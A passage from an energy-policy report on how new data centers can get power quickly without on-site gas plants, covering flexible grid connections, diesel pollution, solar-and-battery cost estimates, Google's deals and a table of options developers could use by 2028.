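Any of these would cost far less than the extra $44 million a year that the same site might pay for on-site gas. The owner's main worry is that the 50 hours could become 500, or that the grid operator could ask for a two-day cut during a winter storm, which would exhaust a four-hour battery. Lenders will want the contract to limit the hours. *Data centers are ready to negotiate flexibility for speed* (Trabish, 2026) reports that technology companies and utilities both want such deals but are still looking for common operating guidelines.

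### Studies and trials of flexibility

The best-known estimate of the potential comes from *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025), by Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University. They compared hourly demand on 22 US grids with the peaks those grids already plan for. They estimated that about 76 GW of new demand could fit under those peaks if the new customers gave up 0.25% of their possible annual consumption, equal to shutting down completely for 22 hours a year. The cuts would last 1.7 hours on average.

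That is more than the 50 GW or so of on-site gas that developers seem likely to build. But the study looked at whether the power system as a whole has enough capacity, not whether particular lines and substations have room. A flexible data center still needs a line to its site, and flexibility helps little where the nearest substation is full for most of the year.

In a May 2025 trial in Phoenix, software from the company Emerald AI cut the power use of a cluster of 256 chips by 25% for three hours during high demand, while keeping the work within agreed performance limits. The result is encouraging for the software, but a cluster that size uses less than half a megawatt, so the trial is weak evidence of whether a tenant paying for a gigawatt would accept the interruptions.

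PJM's requests during the July 2026 heatwaves were a larger test. Data centers used less grid power, but some did so by running diesel generators. In the 100 MW example, covering all 1,500 MWh with diesel would emit about 1,100 tonnes of carbon dioxide, far less than a gas plant emits in a year.

Local pollution is a more serious drawback. A common federal standard for large emergency diesel generators allows about 14 pounds of nitrogen oxides and unburned fuel per MWh. At that rate, 50 hours of partial diesel use would emit around 10 tons, mostly nitrogen oxides. A gas plant that met the limit in xAI's Memphis permit would emit about 35 tons in a year of powering the entire site. The diesel pollution would also come mainly on hot afternoons, when ozone forms most easily. Regulators could avoid the problem by requiring batteries or reduced computing in return for an early connection.

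Shifting computing to other hours doesn't always reduce carbon dioxide emissions either. The MIT Climate Policy Center's *Data Centers and the Grid* (2025) finds that the benefit depends heavily on the regional economics of renewable energy. Flexible demand gives developers a reason to build more wind and solar where they are cheap to build, but shifting work to the night can raise emissions where coal is the cheapest source of power at that time. The climate case for flexible connections therefore rests mainly on the gas plants they make unnecessary.

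### Solar, batteries and some gas

A developer who can't get even a flexible connection could still burn much less gas. The table gives rough estimates for a site that draws a constant 100 MW in a sunny part of the US. Every design includes 160 MW of gas engines to cover long overcast spells.

| Design | Solar | Batteries | Land for solar | Share of electricity from solar | Cost per MWh | Carbon dioxide a year |
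|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas only | None | None | None | 0% | $71 | 350,000 tonnes |
| Gas with daytime solar | 150 MW | None | 900 acres | About 33% | $80 | 230,000 tonnes |
| Solar with batteries for part of the night | 350 MW | 800 MWh | 2,100 acres | About 67% | $119 | 120,000 tonnes |
| Nearly all solar | 600 MW | 1,700 MWh | 3,600 acres | About 97% | $170 | 11,000 tonnes |

The costs are based on $1.3 million per MW for solar, $250 per kilowatt-hour for batteries, $40 per MWh to run the engines, and 10% a year to repay and maintain the equipment. They exclude the small batteries that even a gas plant may need to handle sudden swings.

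The ratios in the last row come from a 2025 study by the energy think tank Ember, which found that 6 GW of solar panels and 17 GWh of batteries could provide 97% of a constant 1 GW in Las Vegas, at $104 per MWh. Ember used average global prices and did not include a backup plant, which helps explain its lower cost. The missing 3% is equivalent to about 260 hours a year without power, far more than a data center's customers would accept, so the gas engines would still be needed.

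The first third of the solar power is fairly cheap, adding $9 per MWh and avoiding carbon dioxide at about $70 a tonne. Going to 97% costs about $250 per tonne avoided, because much of the solar output is wasted in summer and the batteries are expensive. The extra $87 million a year would still be only 7 to 9% of the data center's revenue. A company determined to keep a climate pledge could probably afford that, but a landlord who receives only rent might not.

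A developer with land and permits can usually build a solar farm of this size in one to two years, and batteries can take less. Ordering gas engines takes about as long, and the engines can start running while the solar farm is still being built. Timing also affects the price, because a solar farm that had not begun construction by early July 2026 qualifies for the main federal tax credit only if it is operating by the end of 2027.

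Many sites outside places like West Texas lack the land for this. Cloud is also an obstacle in Britain, where Ember found that the same proportions of solar panels and batteries would meet only 62% of constant demand in Birmingham. British sites would need wind power as well, which usually means a grid connection.

RMI's *Lightening the Load* (2025) considers a broader mix that includes solar, batteries, demand response and virtual power plants. A virtual power plant is a large group of small devices, such as home batteries and thermostats, that an operator controls together. A data center company could free up grid capacity by paying for these in the surrounding area, without having to find thousands of acres of land. RMI illustrates the idea through desktop research, so the idea still needs to be tested at a working data center.

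### How Google avoids on-site gas

Google may provide the strongest evidence that a large data center can open quickly without its own gas plant. In February 2026, Thomas reported that Cleanview had found documents showing how Google was achieving "speed-to-power" without sacrificing its clean energy goals.

Google's public deals suggest how this can work. In August 2025 it announced agreements with Indiana Michigan Power and the Tennessee Valley Authority to reduce the electricity its machine learning uses when their grids are short of power. It also plans a data center beside a new solar and battery plant in Haskell County, Texas. In December 2025 its parent company, Alphabet, agreed to buy Intersect, which develops such sites, for $4.75 billion.

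Few other companies could copy all of this. Google can move work between data centers in different regions, which makes it easier to promise a utility that it will cut its power use, and it can pay for a solar farm without a lender. A developer with one site and one tenant can do neither. Even Google doesn't rely on the public grid everywhere, since it plans nearly 3 GW of on-site power in Texas and Wyoming.

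A company may not get much credit for choosing the harder route under ordinary emissions accounting. McClintock and colleagues propose scoring each power investment by how much it speeds or slows the energy transition. This score could distinguish a deal that adds a new solar and battery plant from one that only claims power from an existing wind farm.

### What developers could use by 2028

Cohen and colleagues argue that grid-connected data centers can be "fast enough" to compete with private gas plants. That is probably true for sites that need only a short line and can accept a few dozen hours of cuts in grid power, but not for those that need a new transmission line. The next table shows who could realistically use each option by the end of 2028.

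| Option | Who could use it by 2028 | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Full grid connection | Projects well advanced in the queue, or beside spare capacity | New lines often take 5 to 10 years |
| Flexible connection | Sites with a usable line nearby, where the grid is short only at peak times | Uncertain hours of cuts, and diesel backup |
| Bring your own generation | Developers who can add batteries or renewables quickly, or already have a place in line for turbines | Slow delivery of large turbines, and weak climate rules in many US regions |
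| Clean power paired with an existing peaker | Sites near a suitable plant with land for solar or wind | Needs a willing plant owner and the utility's approval |
| Solar and batteries with some gas | Sites with cheap land and plenty of sun, especially in West Texas and the Southwest | Land, and the cost of a full-size backup plant |
| New nuclear or geothermal | Very few | Still early and expensive |

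Texas has the most planned gas plants and some of the best conditions for solar power, so the solar option could reduce emissions there even if the grid queue doesn't move. In Northern Virginia and central Ohio, where land is scarcer and waits are long, a flexible connection is more promising, but only if the utility can bring a line to the site. A developer who needs several hundred megawatts by 2028 and has neither land nor a usable line will still find gas the fastest choice.
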